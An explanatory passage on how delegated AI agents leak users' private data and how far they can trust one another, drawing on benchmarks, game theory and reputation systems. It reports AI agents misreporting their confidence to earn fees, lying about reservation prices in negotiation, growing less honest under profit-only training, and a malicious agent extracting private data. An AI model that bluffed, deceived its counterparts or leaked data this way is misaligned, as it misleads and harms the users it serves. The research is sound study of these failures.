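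Now suppose the user needs dialysis during her trip and wants a room near a particular clinic. If the agent asks each hotel how far it is from the clinic, it discloses her illness without naming it. How much a hotel can infer depends on what else it knows, such as that she will be out every other morning. Contextual integrity gives the right answer here only if the type of information includes what the recipient can infer. The agent could avoid the problem by measuring the distances on a map and asking hotels only about prices and vacancies. The company that provides the map would then learn about the clinic, but not necessarily who the patient is.

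Contextual integrity is less helpful with the $260 limit. Buyers and sellers normally keep their limits to themselves, so disclosing the figure would breach a norm. But the agent can't use that norm to work out how much a disclosure would cost or whether it might ever be worthwhile. Once a hotel's agent knows the limit, it may charge the full $260. The booking agent can also reveal the limit without stating it. If its offers rise from $200 to $235, $250 and $257, the hotel's agent can guess where they will stop.

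### What secrecy costs

If both sides hide their limits, they will sometimes fail to make a deal that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no way of organising the trade can fully prevent this. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item. Each knows what the item is worth to them but knows only the probability distribution of the other's value. The two values are independent and vary continuously over ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain. Under these conditions, no procedure has all four of these properties:

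- Efficiency: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Incentives: each side does best by following the procedure if the other does.
- Participation: neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- Balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.

The difficulty appears in a procedure where both sides report their values. If they trade, the buyer pays the amount the seller reported and the seller receives the amount the buyer reported. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and an outsider would have to cover the difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

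Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure that needs no subsidy. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they do not trade. Suppose that the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the standard equilibrium, over the values at which a trade is possible, they name:

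buyer's offer = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's offer = (2/3)c + 1/4

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only if v − c is at least 1/4, so they miss every trade with a smaller gain. The difference d = v − c has density 1 − d for values between 0 and 1. If they made every worthwhile trade, their expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives their actual expected gain, 9/64, which is about 84% of the maximum. A trade would be worthwhile 50% of the time and they trade only 28% of the time, but the trades they miss are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure without a subsidy can achieve a higher expected gain in this case.

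In the hotel example, suppose that values and costs range from $100 to $300 and that the user lets her agent go up to $260. The agent offers about $223. A hotel with a cost of $180 asks for about $203, and they agree on $213. A hotel with a cost of $220 asks for $230, and the negotiation fails, even though a price of $240 would have left each side $20 better off.

If the hotel knew her limit and could insist on $260, they would trade whenever its cost was below that. Averaged over all possible costs, the total gain would rise from about $58 to $64, but the hotel would get all of it. Keeping the limit secret therefore reduces the total gain by about $6 per negotiation, but gives the user an average gain of about $30 instead of nothing. The loss from secrecy shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and a hotel faces many customers who can each choose other hotels.

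In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar trade-off among language models. They built 200 negotiations among three to seven agents. Each negotiation had a solution if the agents knew one another's private facts. Models that leaked more tended to satisfy more of the requirements for a deal. GPT-5 was an exception, leaking the least and generally satisfying the most. However, it got all parties to accept one proposal in only 5.3% of negotiations, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4, which leaked the most. With only five models, this is weak evidence that leaking caused the better results.

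Telling the agents which facts to keep private helped only a little. GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of them with that instruction and 35.1% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7% with it and 56.0% without it. Most of the leaks were hints or partial disclosures. *PiSAs* (2026) notes that *MAGPIE* attaches a penalty to each private item and does not judge who may receive it. *MAGPIE* therefore tests secrecy more than contextual integrity.

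### Leaks when nobody is trying to extract anything

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) studies agents that nobody is trying to trick. Its benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. For each request, the agent's message must include some items and leave out others. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items.

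The 15 agents leaked private information in 67.9% of cases on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Agents that were good at the task did not reliably leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of cases but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of cases, partly because it refused or avoided 41.9% of the requests. When it did respond, it leaked 32.4% of the time.

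Even the most careful agent made mistakes that a person would probably avoid. In a smaller test, where the agents had to operate the applications themselves, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send someone called Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all twelve, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. It leaked private information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output.

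Ordinary users would probably see lower leak rates, because Goel and Gurevych used a search procedure that favoured scenarios in which other models had leaked information. They advise reading the results as a ranking of agents.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark called AgentCIScope. Its 936 tasks cover 11 applications, among them Gmail, Slack and two travel-booking services. They tested 12 combinations of a model and a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. On the first run, leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. All 12 combinations completed more than 93% of the tasks. Leak rates also differed between frameworks running the same model, with Claude Opus 5 leaking in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw.

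Results also varied from run to run. When each agent repeated every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak across the five runs was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than on the first run alone. The five-run share is more relevant to a user who sends her agent on the same kind of errand every week.

The agents protected some types of information better than others. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The models seem to recognise information that is sensitive almost everywhere, but often fail to recognise information whose sensitivity depends on who receives it. A travel agent handles a lot of this context-dependent information. Like Goel and Gurevych's rates, these are not estimates for everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which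 another agent had already leaked, and worded them in ways that encouraged agents to include too much.

### Leaks to agents that ask

A hotel's agent may also try to get private information out of the booking agent. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa and colleagues had AI assistants plan trips, house purchases and insurance with a service provider's agent that was secretly malicious. The malicious agent made 611 attempts to obtain private information, each with a plausible reason, and typically began after two or three turns of normal cooperation. In travel planning, the success rate of these attempts ranged from 28% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% against GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 83% of the required parts of the plan, compared with 97% for GPT-5. All seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

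Requests for private data succeeded more often when they were connected to the task. In the insurance tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away 58% of the unrelated data that the other agent asked for, 83% of the related but unnecessary data, and 94% of the data that it should have shared only in a less detailed form. It leaked health information in 96% of attempts to obtain it in insurance, where health is relevant, and in 50% of attempts in real estate. A hotel's agent that asks for a diagnosis to choose a suitable room is making this kind of task-related request.

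Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how disclosing a user's bargaining limit affects the deal an agent gets. In the paper's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents negotiate refunds, bills, rents and sales for a simulated user against a counterpart that follows a fixed program. If an agent states the user's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. Liu scores each deal from 0, for terms exactly at the limit, to 1, for the best terms available to an agent that breaches no duty to its user. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the user's limit and changed nothing else, the agent's score fell to 0.

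Language models often made this mistake unprompted. The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and 16 of them disclosed it more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. In one case, a Gemma 4 model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit and added that its client would complain to the regulator unless the credit was at least $145. The provider gave $145. That model was the best of the 17 overall and disclosed the limit in only 2% of its negotiations.

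Liu's counterpart is deliberately harsh, and the paper cites evidence that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the measured loss from a disclosure is a worst case. But the benchmark counts only explicit statements, so it misses limits that agents reveal through the pattern of their offers. It also includes none of the leading proprietary models.

An agent that reveals nothing also does badly in these tests. The counterpart offers better terms when the agent shows relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or escalates the dispute where that is possible. The careful rule-based agent did both when useful, and it reached the right outcome without breaching a duty in 92% of scenarios. Two agents that kept every secret but never shared evidence or escalated did so in only 13% and 15% of scenarios.

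### Planning what to share before acting

Once an agent has drafted a message, it is hard to tell what the recipient could infer from it. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, therefore have an agent plan its information flows before it acts. In the dialysis example, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent rates how sensitive the data are and looks for information that would move from one context to another, here from health care to travel.
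2. It divides the task into steps and lists the information that each step would send. For each item, it records the subject, the original source and purpose, and what the recipient already knows.
3. It works out what each recipient could infer. A hotel that knows the clinic's name could infer that the guest has kidney disease.
4. It checks every flow, including the inferred ones, against the norms of the setting the information came from.
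5. It approves the plan, blocks it or consults the user. Before consulting her, it considers leaving the item out, making it less precise or masking part of it. For example, it could ask about hotels in the clinic's district without mentioning the clinic.

A second copy of the model then carries out the approved plan. Staab and colleagues tested the method on 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. The agent handled a user's email, calendar and notes. Each sensitive fact had a hidden list of people allowed to know it, and the agent could complete every task without telling anyone else. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a leak and the average usefulness score, where 1 means the agent did everything the user wanted.

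| Model | Leaks without planning | Leaks with planning | Usefulness without planning | Usefulness with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 3.4% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 6.6% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 4.9% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9% | 9.3% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% | 6.0% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

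Planning cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. This reduction matters more over a sequence of tasks, because small risks accumulate. An agent that leaks in 10.5% of tasks has only a 51% chance of completing six without a leak, if leaks are independent across tasks. Planning raised the share of sequences that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed without a leak from 52.9% to 75.1%.

Usefulness fell for every model, but much of the loss may be avoidable. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks with planning that it had completed without planning. In 201 of them, neither version had leaked anything, so failing the task did not improve privacy. Most often, the agent acted but left out required details or got them wrong. With planning, this model also took about 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

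Staab and colleagues examined 200 of the leaks that remained. In about half of them, the plan included more detail than the recipient needed, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. The later checks rarely corrected these mistakes.

The method can also ask the user to approve a flow when the agent is unsure. To measure the effect, Staab and colleagues first counted a sequence as successful if it had no leak and an average usefulness of at least 0.5. They then recounted, treating any plan the user had approved as acceptable. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 69.9% to 98.2%, but it consulted the user in 89.4% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro consulted the user in 25.3% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 67.8% to 79.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in only 3.1% of tasks, and its success rate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

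These gains are little evidence of what would happen with real users. A language model played the user and approved most requests, and the recount counted each approval as a success. A real user who received requests on nine tasks out of ten would probably approve them out of habit.

### Choosing among the defences

The surest way to keep an agent from revealing a fact is to withhold it from the agent, because then no request, however plausible, can extract it. Staab and colleagues describe an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that limits an agent to the data its task requires before the agent deals with outsiders. However, someone has to decide in advance what the task requires, and Gomaa and colleagues point out that useful and private details often appear in the same document.

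Withholding data can also make the agent less useful. If the hotel agent does not know the user's $260 limit, it cannot disclose that figure, but it also cannot tell whether a $230 room is worth a call to her. One solution would be to keep the limit in a separate program that tells the agent only whether to accept an offer, reject it or call her. The agent would then have no figure to disclose, although its behaviour could still provide clues about the limit.

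Filtering outgoing messages lets the agent keep using all its data, but the filter has to take the task into account. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private items from the messages of three agents. The share of cases with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share in which the message included everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about what the recipient needed, so it removed required items too. A filter that looks for medical terms would make the opposite error and let through a question about the distance to a clinic's street address, because the question contains no medical terms.

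Written rules cost much less, but results depend heavily on what the rules require. Goel and Gurevych gave the same three agents one of three sets of specific rules. When the agents responded, they leaked 51.7% of the time without rules and between 15.8% and 19.0% with them. They also completed more tasks with the rules. One set required the agent to name the recipient and the norms that applied to that person before writing anything, which is a short form of planning. But when Staab and colleagues simply told three models to protect the user's privacy, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

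Limiting which agreements an agent can make does not protect its user's information. Liu added a software guard that stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosures, because it did not read the agent's messages. Similarly, a $200 limit on a payment card does not stop an agent from telling a hotel that its user would pay $260. Planning covers messages as well as actions, but in Staab and colleagues' version no software enforces the plan, so the agent that carries it out can still send something the plan did not allow.

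Asking the user is most useful when the answer depends on her own attitude, such as whether she minds a hotel knowing about her dialysis. The general rule for asking applies here, with the harm from a disclosure in place of the cost of a wrong booking. But the agent can often cancel a wrong booking, while it cannot take back a diagnosis it has disclosed. It should therefore ask before disclosing health information even when it is fairly sure she would agree, and the question should state who would learn what.

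## Deciding whether to trust another agent

The hotel agent has to decide what to believe as well as what to reveal. A hotel's agent has already claimed that only two rooms are left, and a sub-agent has claimed to have compared every nearby hotel. Now a reseller it has never dealt with offers a room for $30 less than the hotel charges.

### What trust consists of

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust rests on beliefs about the other party's ability, its willingness to do the task and the circumstances in which it will act. These beliefs produce a continuous degree of trust and an estimate of risk. The truster then makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to rely on the other party, and trusters differ in how much risk they will accept. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis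 of commerce, because people who trade are simply calculating risks. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that the probabilities in such a calculation have to be based on beliefs like these.

In one example, a father wonders whether his daughter is safe with a boy from her school. He asks his son what the boy is like, rather than how likely an assault is, because a description of the boy tells him why he should or shouldn't worry.

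How an agent should respond to doubts about another agent depends on the reason for them. Suppose the hotel agent thinks there is a 25% chance that its sub-agent's comparison is wrong. If it doubts the sub-agent's ability, it can assign a simpler task. If the problem is a booking site that keeps crashing, the hotel agent can wait an hour. If the sub-agent's operator earns commission from one hotel chain, neither response will help, and the hotel agent should get its comparison elsewhere.

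Willingness is the hardest of the three beliefs to apply to software. In *Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) later extend the concept to instruments and technologies. For an AI agent, willingness can mean what its training and instructions lead it to do, and for whom. The hotel's agent may be willing to serve the hotel, which is why the booking agent should doubt its claim about the last two rooms.

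### Reputation, identity and verification

An agent's reputation is what others believe about it from its record or from reports. A good reputation is evidence that the agent can be trusted, but it may be undeserved. Proof of identity establishes who is making a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

Verifying the result can make trust unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues call delegation "trustless" when someone can check the outcome easily, as with a mathematical proof. Tasks whose results are hard to check need either a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. The hotel agent could ask the hotel to confirm the reseller's reservation before it pays. It would then depend much less on the reseller's honesty about the reservation and would rely instead on the hotel, which has less reason to lie about it.

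Partial checks also help. If the sub-agent skipped three hotels in every ten, checking three at random would reveal at least one skipped hotel about two times in three. The agent can't verify a hotel's claim that few rooms are left, but it can book a refundable room and keep looking, so it loses little whether or not the claim is true.

When the agent can't check or insure itself in this way, it has to estimate how reliable the other party is. Tomašev and colleagues call the goal trust calibration, which means matching trust to the delegate's real capabilities. They point out that the delegator must also know its own capabilities, since it could do the task itself instead.

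### Scoring a track record

Researchers on multi-agent systems usually estimate reliability from past dealings. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, set out a simple method that later systems built on. Let p be the unknown probability that an agent performs well. Before any dealings, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each success multiplies the likelihood of a given p by p, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After r successes and s failures, the probability density of p is therefore proportional to:

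pʳ(1 − p)ˢ

This is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its mean, which is also the probability of success in the next dealing, is:

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

An agent with no record scores 1/2. An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures scores 9/12 = 0.75, slightly below its raw success rate of 0.80, because ten dealings are not much evidence. The distribution also shows how uncertain the score is, with about a 12% chance that this agent's true success rate is below 0.60. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the score would be 0.79 and that chance would be negligible.

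Whether 0.75 is high enough depends on the stakes. The user saves $30 if the reseller's booking is genuine and loses $150 if it is worthless. If p is the probability that the booking is genuine, she can expect to gain from relying on the reseller only if 30p > 150(1 − p), so p must be above 0.83. If her card issuer would refund most of the payment, so that a worthless booking left her only $20 worse off, p need only be above 0.4. The agent should then accept the offer, although its estimate of p is still 0.75.

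The score also combines beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone want to keep separate. A reseller that sometimes makes mistakes and one that cheats on every fourth booking can both score 0.75. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues object that numerical scores lose important properties of trust and reputation, and instead formalize both using qualitative concepts such as goals and capabilities. A practical compromise would be to count different kinds of failure separately.

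### Reports from other agents

The booking agent may never have dealt with the reseller and need to ask other agents. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reputation of the agent that gives it. If the booking agent trusted the other agents completely, it could add the successes and failures they report to its own record of the reseller without discounting them.

Suppose a witness reports 8 successes and 2 failures with the reseller, and that the booking agent has had 8 good reports and 2 bad ones from this witness. The calculation has three steps:

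1. Turn each record into shares of belief. Dividing by r + s + 2 = 12 gives 8/12 in favour, 2/12 against and 2/12 unknown.
2. Multiply the reseller's shares for and against by the witness's share in favour. This gives 8/12 × 8/12 = 4/9 in favour and 8/12 × 2/12 = 1/9 against. The remaining 4/9 is unknown.
3. Turn the shares back into counts by doubling each one and dividing it by the unknown share. This gives 2 successes and 0.5 failures.

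The witness's ten dealings therefore count as two and a half. If the booking agent has had 3 successes and 1 failure of its own with the reseller, the combined score is (3 + 2 + 1)/(4 + 2.5 + 2), or about 0.71. A witness gains little by exaggerating, since this witness's report would never count for more than four dealings even if it claimed a million. Reports from witnesses with no record are given no weight.

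An agent can be a good trading partner but an unreliable witness about other agents, so some systems score the two roles separately. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes one called TRAVOS, which estimates each witness's reliability from its earlier reports and reduces the weight of its new reports accordingly. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) describes another approach, in which an agent counts how often it and the witness have agreed about other agents and puts those counts into the same beta formula.

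Adding reports together assumes that they are independent, which is a strong assumption for AI agents. Twenty booking agents built on the same model may all have read the same web page about the reseller, in which case their reports provide little more evidence than a single report would.

### How a record can mislead

An agent can discard a bad record by changing its name. An agent with 2 successes and 8 failures scores 0.25, but under a new name it would score 0.5. The booking agent could remove this incentive by starting every unknown agent at 0.25, but honest newcomers would then find it hard to get their first customers.

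An agent can also build a good record to exploit it later. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first. Weighting feedback by the value of the transaction makes a good record more expensive to build, because twenty honest $10 sales then count only as much as one $200 sale. Building a record by cooperating in conversation is even easier. If an agent had counted each of the two or three cooperative turns that typically preceded the attacks in *ConVerse* as a success, its score for the attacker would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.8 before the attack.

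False ratings are a problem even for systems designed to detect them. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a filter, based on majority opinion, for the beta system. The filter pools all the ratings of a seller into one score and calculates the distribution implied by each buyer's ratings alone. If the pooled score falls in an extreme tail of a buyer's distribution, the filter removes that buyer and recalculates the score. It repeats this until it removes no one else.

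Suppose each honest buyer reports 2 successes and 8 failures with a bad reseller, each fake buyer reports 10 successes, and the filter cuts off 5% at each end. With 20 honest buyers and 5 fake ones, the pooled score is 0.36, and the filter lowers it to 0.20 by removing the fake buyers. With 5 honest buyers and 20 fake ones, the pooled score is 0.84, and the filter raises it to 0.995 by removing the honest buyers. Someone who can create identities freely can therefore add enough fake buyers to make the filter remove the honest ones.

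A record can also become outdated without any dishonesty. A company may change its agent's model, instructions or tools but keep the agent's name. Suppose an agent had 90 successes and 10 failures with its old model, and the new one succeeds only half the time. After 20 more tasks, the beta score would still be about 0.83.

Jøsang and Ismail address this by gradually discounting old feedback, multiplying all past counts by a factor such as 0.9 whenever new feedback arrives. The score would then fall to about 0.54 after the same 20 tasks. But with this factor an agent never has more than about ten dealings' worth of evidence, so its estimate for a reliable partner stays roughly three times as uncertain as it would be with all 100 dealings. If companies announced model changes, others could discount the record only when a change occurred.

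### What a credential proves

A digital credential makes it harder for an agent to abandon its identity or impersonate another. It works much like the certificate that lets a browser check the identity of a bank's website. An issuer that a booking agent already accepts signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to a hotel's agent. The hotel's agent signs its messages with the matching secret key, and the booking agent checks both signatures. Valid signatures show that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

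A credential can carry other statements as well, but each of them leaves something open:

| What the credential states | What a valid signature establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent | The issuer linked this key to that operator | Whether the operator is honest, or someone has stolen the key |
| What the agent may do, such as spend up to $200 | The issuer recorded this grant of authority | Whether the principal has since withdrawn it, or would want this particular booking |
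| Which model runs the agent | The issuer stated this when it signed | Whether the operator has changed the model since |
| How past tasks went | The issuer vouches for this record | Whether the ratings were genuine and the next task is similar |

The booking agent can't tell from any of these statements whether two rooms are really left, because a hotel's agent can sign a false claim as easily as a true one. But the user can later use the signature to prove what the hotel's agent claimed, and complain to a company that has money and a reputation to protect.

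A credential does less to support reputation if an agent can easily get another one. If an issuer gives a new credential to anyone who asks, an agent can still escape a bad record, and a cheat can still create twenty fake witnesses. The issuer can prevent this by tying each credential to a registered company or by requiring a deposit larger than the gain from cheating, but either requirement also keeps out some honest small operators. A credential may not need to name the user. A hotel needs to know that the booking agent has authority to pay, and a credential could show that without the user's name.

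### The Confidence Game

A user often wants to know whether an agent can do a particular task, not just whether it is reliable in general, and the agent may be the only one who can tell her. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when the agent also earns money from her decision.

In each round of the game, the user faces a task and can either do it herself, which takes effort e, or pay the agent a fee c. She always succeeds on her own, but the agent may fail. Success is worth r to her, where r > e > c. The agent earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. Its payoff is the weighted sum of its fees over two rounds, with weight δ on the first and 1 − δ on the second.

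Each task is either easy or hard for the agent. The agent knows its chance of success, which is high for easy tasks and low for hard ones, and it reports "high" or "low" to the user. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. Agents also differ in ability, and a more able agent finds more of its tasks easy. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she can find out whether it would succeed at a task only by delegating that task.

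Doing the task herself is worth r − e to the user. Delegating it is worth rp − c, where p is her estimate of the agent's chance of success. She should therefore delegate if:

p > 1 − (e − c)/r

Suppose the right hotel room is worth $10 to the user, finding it herself takes time she values at $6, and the agent charges $2. She gains from delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (6 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, she wants to delegate only the easy ones.

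In the final round, a strategic agent has no future trust to protect. If the user delegates after a high report, it reports "high" every time. Suppose that 30% of tasks are easy and that the agent is honest with probability h. A high report then comes either from an easy task (0.3) or from a strategic agent with a hard one (0.7(1 − h)). Since 0.6 lies halfway between 0.9 and 0.3, the user should delegate only if at least half of the high reports come from easy tasks:

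0.3 ≥ 0.7(1 − h), which gives h ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57

Greater ability can make up for less honesty. If 40% of tasks were easy, h would need to be only 1/3.

Even above the threshold, bluffing costs the user money. An honest agent would earn her an average of $0.90 per task, because she earns $3 more by delegating an easy task than by doing it herself. If h is 0.8, strategic agents also persuade her to delegate hard tasks. This happens on 14% of all tasks and she loses $3 each time, so her average gain falls to $0.48.

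### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round, even though agents in the first round care about the second. Suppose the user believed every report. She would take a high report as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore report "high", collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed.

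How much the agent bluffs in the first round depends on how a failure would affect the user's trust. If she would still trust it after a failure, it always bluffs. If one failure would end her trust, bluffing on a hard task earns the agent δc immediately, but it loses the second fee, (1 − δ)c, if it fails. With a 30% chance of success, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − δ)c, so always bluffing pays if δ > 0.7(1 − δ), or δ above about 0.41.

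A more patient agent still bluffs some of the time. If it never bluffed, the user would again forgive every failure, so the agent could bluff without penalty. Within this range of patience, how often it bluffs does not depend on exactly how patient it is. In the main form of this equilibrium, it bluffs more often when the user trusts it more, because a user who thinks the agent is honest and able is more likely to blame a failure on luck.

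An agent may also hide its confidence, because the user learns nothing about the tasks she doesn't delegate. In equilibrium, an agent does this only when the user thinks that honest agents are a minority, and such an agent also bluffs on some hard tasks.

Unlike the cheap talk discussed earlier, this game lets the user learn from results, but she can't change what the agent earns. Paying only for success wouldn't be enough, because bluffing on a hard task with a 30% chance of success would still earn the agent $0.60 on average, while a low report would earn it nothing. Suppose the company behind the agent also had to pay the user $1 for each failure. In a single round, a bluff would then earn 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −$0.10 on average, while an easy task would earn 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = $1.70. Like the screening contract described earlier, this remedy needs a verifiable outcome and a company that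 can pay.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the agent. They told it the rules, its true chance of success (0.85 or 0.15), the user's beliefs about it and the weight on each round. The user was a formula that followed the theory. They ran 20 attempts at each kind of task for each of 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, which produced 3,999 valid reports. Because the model was told its true chance of success, a wrong report could not come from misjudging its own ability.

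The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of easy tasks. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time on average in 16 cases where a strategic agent should always bluff. The payoffs it stated imply that it underestimated both how willing the user was to delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

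Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a user would lose over two rounds because of these reports. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A sophisticated user, who knows how often strategic agents bluff and judges the mix of agents correctly, still cannot avoid 71% of that loss, because she cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones when both produce the same report. The naive user therefore keeps about 32% of the possible gains and the sophisticated user about 52%.

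If all agents are strategic, a naive user does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents are highly able. But when more than 73% are highly able, a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates the agents' ability does worse than a naive one, because she turns down too much good work.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics problems correctly. It answered each question once in a plain prompt and once inside the game.

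| | Plain prompt | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Correct when stated confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |

The last row matters most to a user choosing which tasks to delegate. Inside the game, the model's confidence was only about half as useful for judging whether an answer was right. Part of the increase in overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain.

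### What the revenue motive does and does not show

In the prompt, the model was told that it was "STRATEGIC", that its reports need not match the truth and that it should maximise its fees. The experiment shows that this model will misreport its confidence when given that goal and permission to misreport, but not that deployed agents have the goal. A booking agent does not receive the $2 fee, and an ordinary user doesn't ask it to care about its operator's revenue.

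The 56% figure also depends on the prompt's wording. Arghal and colleagues tried several versions, and the rate of bluffing ranged from 56% to 86% in the five they considered usable. In the worst case, a naive user lost 85% of the possible gains. Their main results come from the version with the least bluffing, but all of them are based on one model and a user who follows a formula.

The company that runs an agent has a revenue motive, which it could pass on to the agent in two ways. It could add instructions that the user never sees. Wording affected the results of these tests, which suggests that such instructions would work. It could also reward the model in training for keeping customers, which could lead to dishonesty that nobody asked for. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback led models to flatter and manipulate people. Finding out whether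 this makes commercial agents overstate their confidence would require testing those agents in use.

A user has reason to discount an agent's stated confidence even if the agent has no motive to bluff. With the plain prompt, the model was already overconfident by about 10 percentage points. She could record how often the agent succeeds when it claims to be 90% sure, and use that success rate instead of the claim. The record would also reveal bluffing, but only on the tasks she delegates.

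### How readily agents believe one another

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested language models on both sides of a negotiation. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, both running the same model, bargained over everyday goods such as rice and soap. They followed Chatterjee and Samuelson's midpoint procedure, but with up to six rounds and a message alongside each price. The buyer always valued the goods more than the seller did, so a deal was always worthwhile.

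In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and the range of its opponent's. GPT-5.2, which was given all the facts, then read each conversation. It scored the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), and the other agent's credulity from 0 (ignores every claim) to 4 (believes everything). An honesty score of 2 meant the agent withheld information without lying, and a credulity score of 2 meant it evaluated claims critically.

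All five models were fairly dishonest when they knew more than the other side, with average scores between 1.0 and 1.3. Most of their statements were misleading rather than flatly false, but in one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The less-informed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7. Agents were more sceptical when neither side knew the other's limit, scoring 1.4 to 2.1.

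Yet the trusting agents did better. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit got 62% to 68%. Economic theory predicts the reverse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed ones conceded towards those prices. An agent can therefore sound credulous and still hold firm on price, so a credulity score based on its messages is a poor measure of how much money it will lose. The scores also come from a single AI judge, which was itself one of the five models.

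The results changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its gains from the deal. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the available gains, and trained sellers by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, although deception was not part of the reward. This is better evidence than the Confidence Game that a commercial objective can make an agent less honest without an instruction to be strategic, though it comes from one small model.

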